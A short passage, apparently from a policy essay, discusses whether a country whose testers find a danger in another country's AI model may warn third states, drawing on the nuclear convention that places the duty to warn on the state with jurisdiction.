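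None of these arrangements settles whether Britain could warn China about an American company's model if the US government objected. British ministers could send the warning anyway, but they might fear losing access to the next model. The nuclear convention places the duty to warn on the state with jurisdiction over the dangerous activity. For a model that an American company runs, that would most naturally be the United States, even if British testers had found the danger. Governments that copied the convention would therefore have to add a separate duty, or at least a right, for the country that discovers a danger to warn others.
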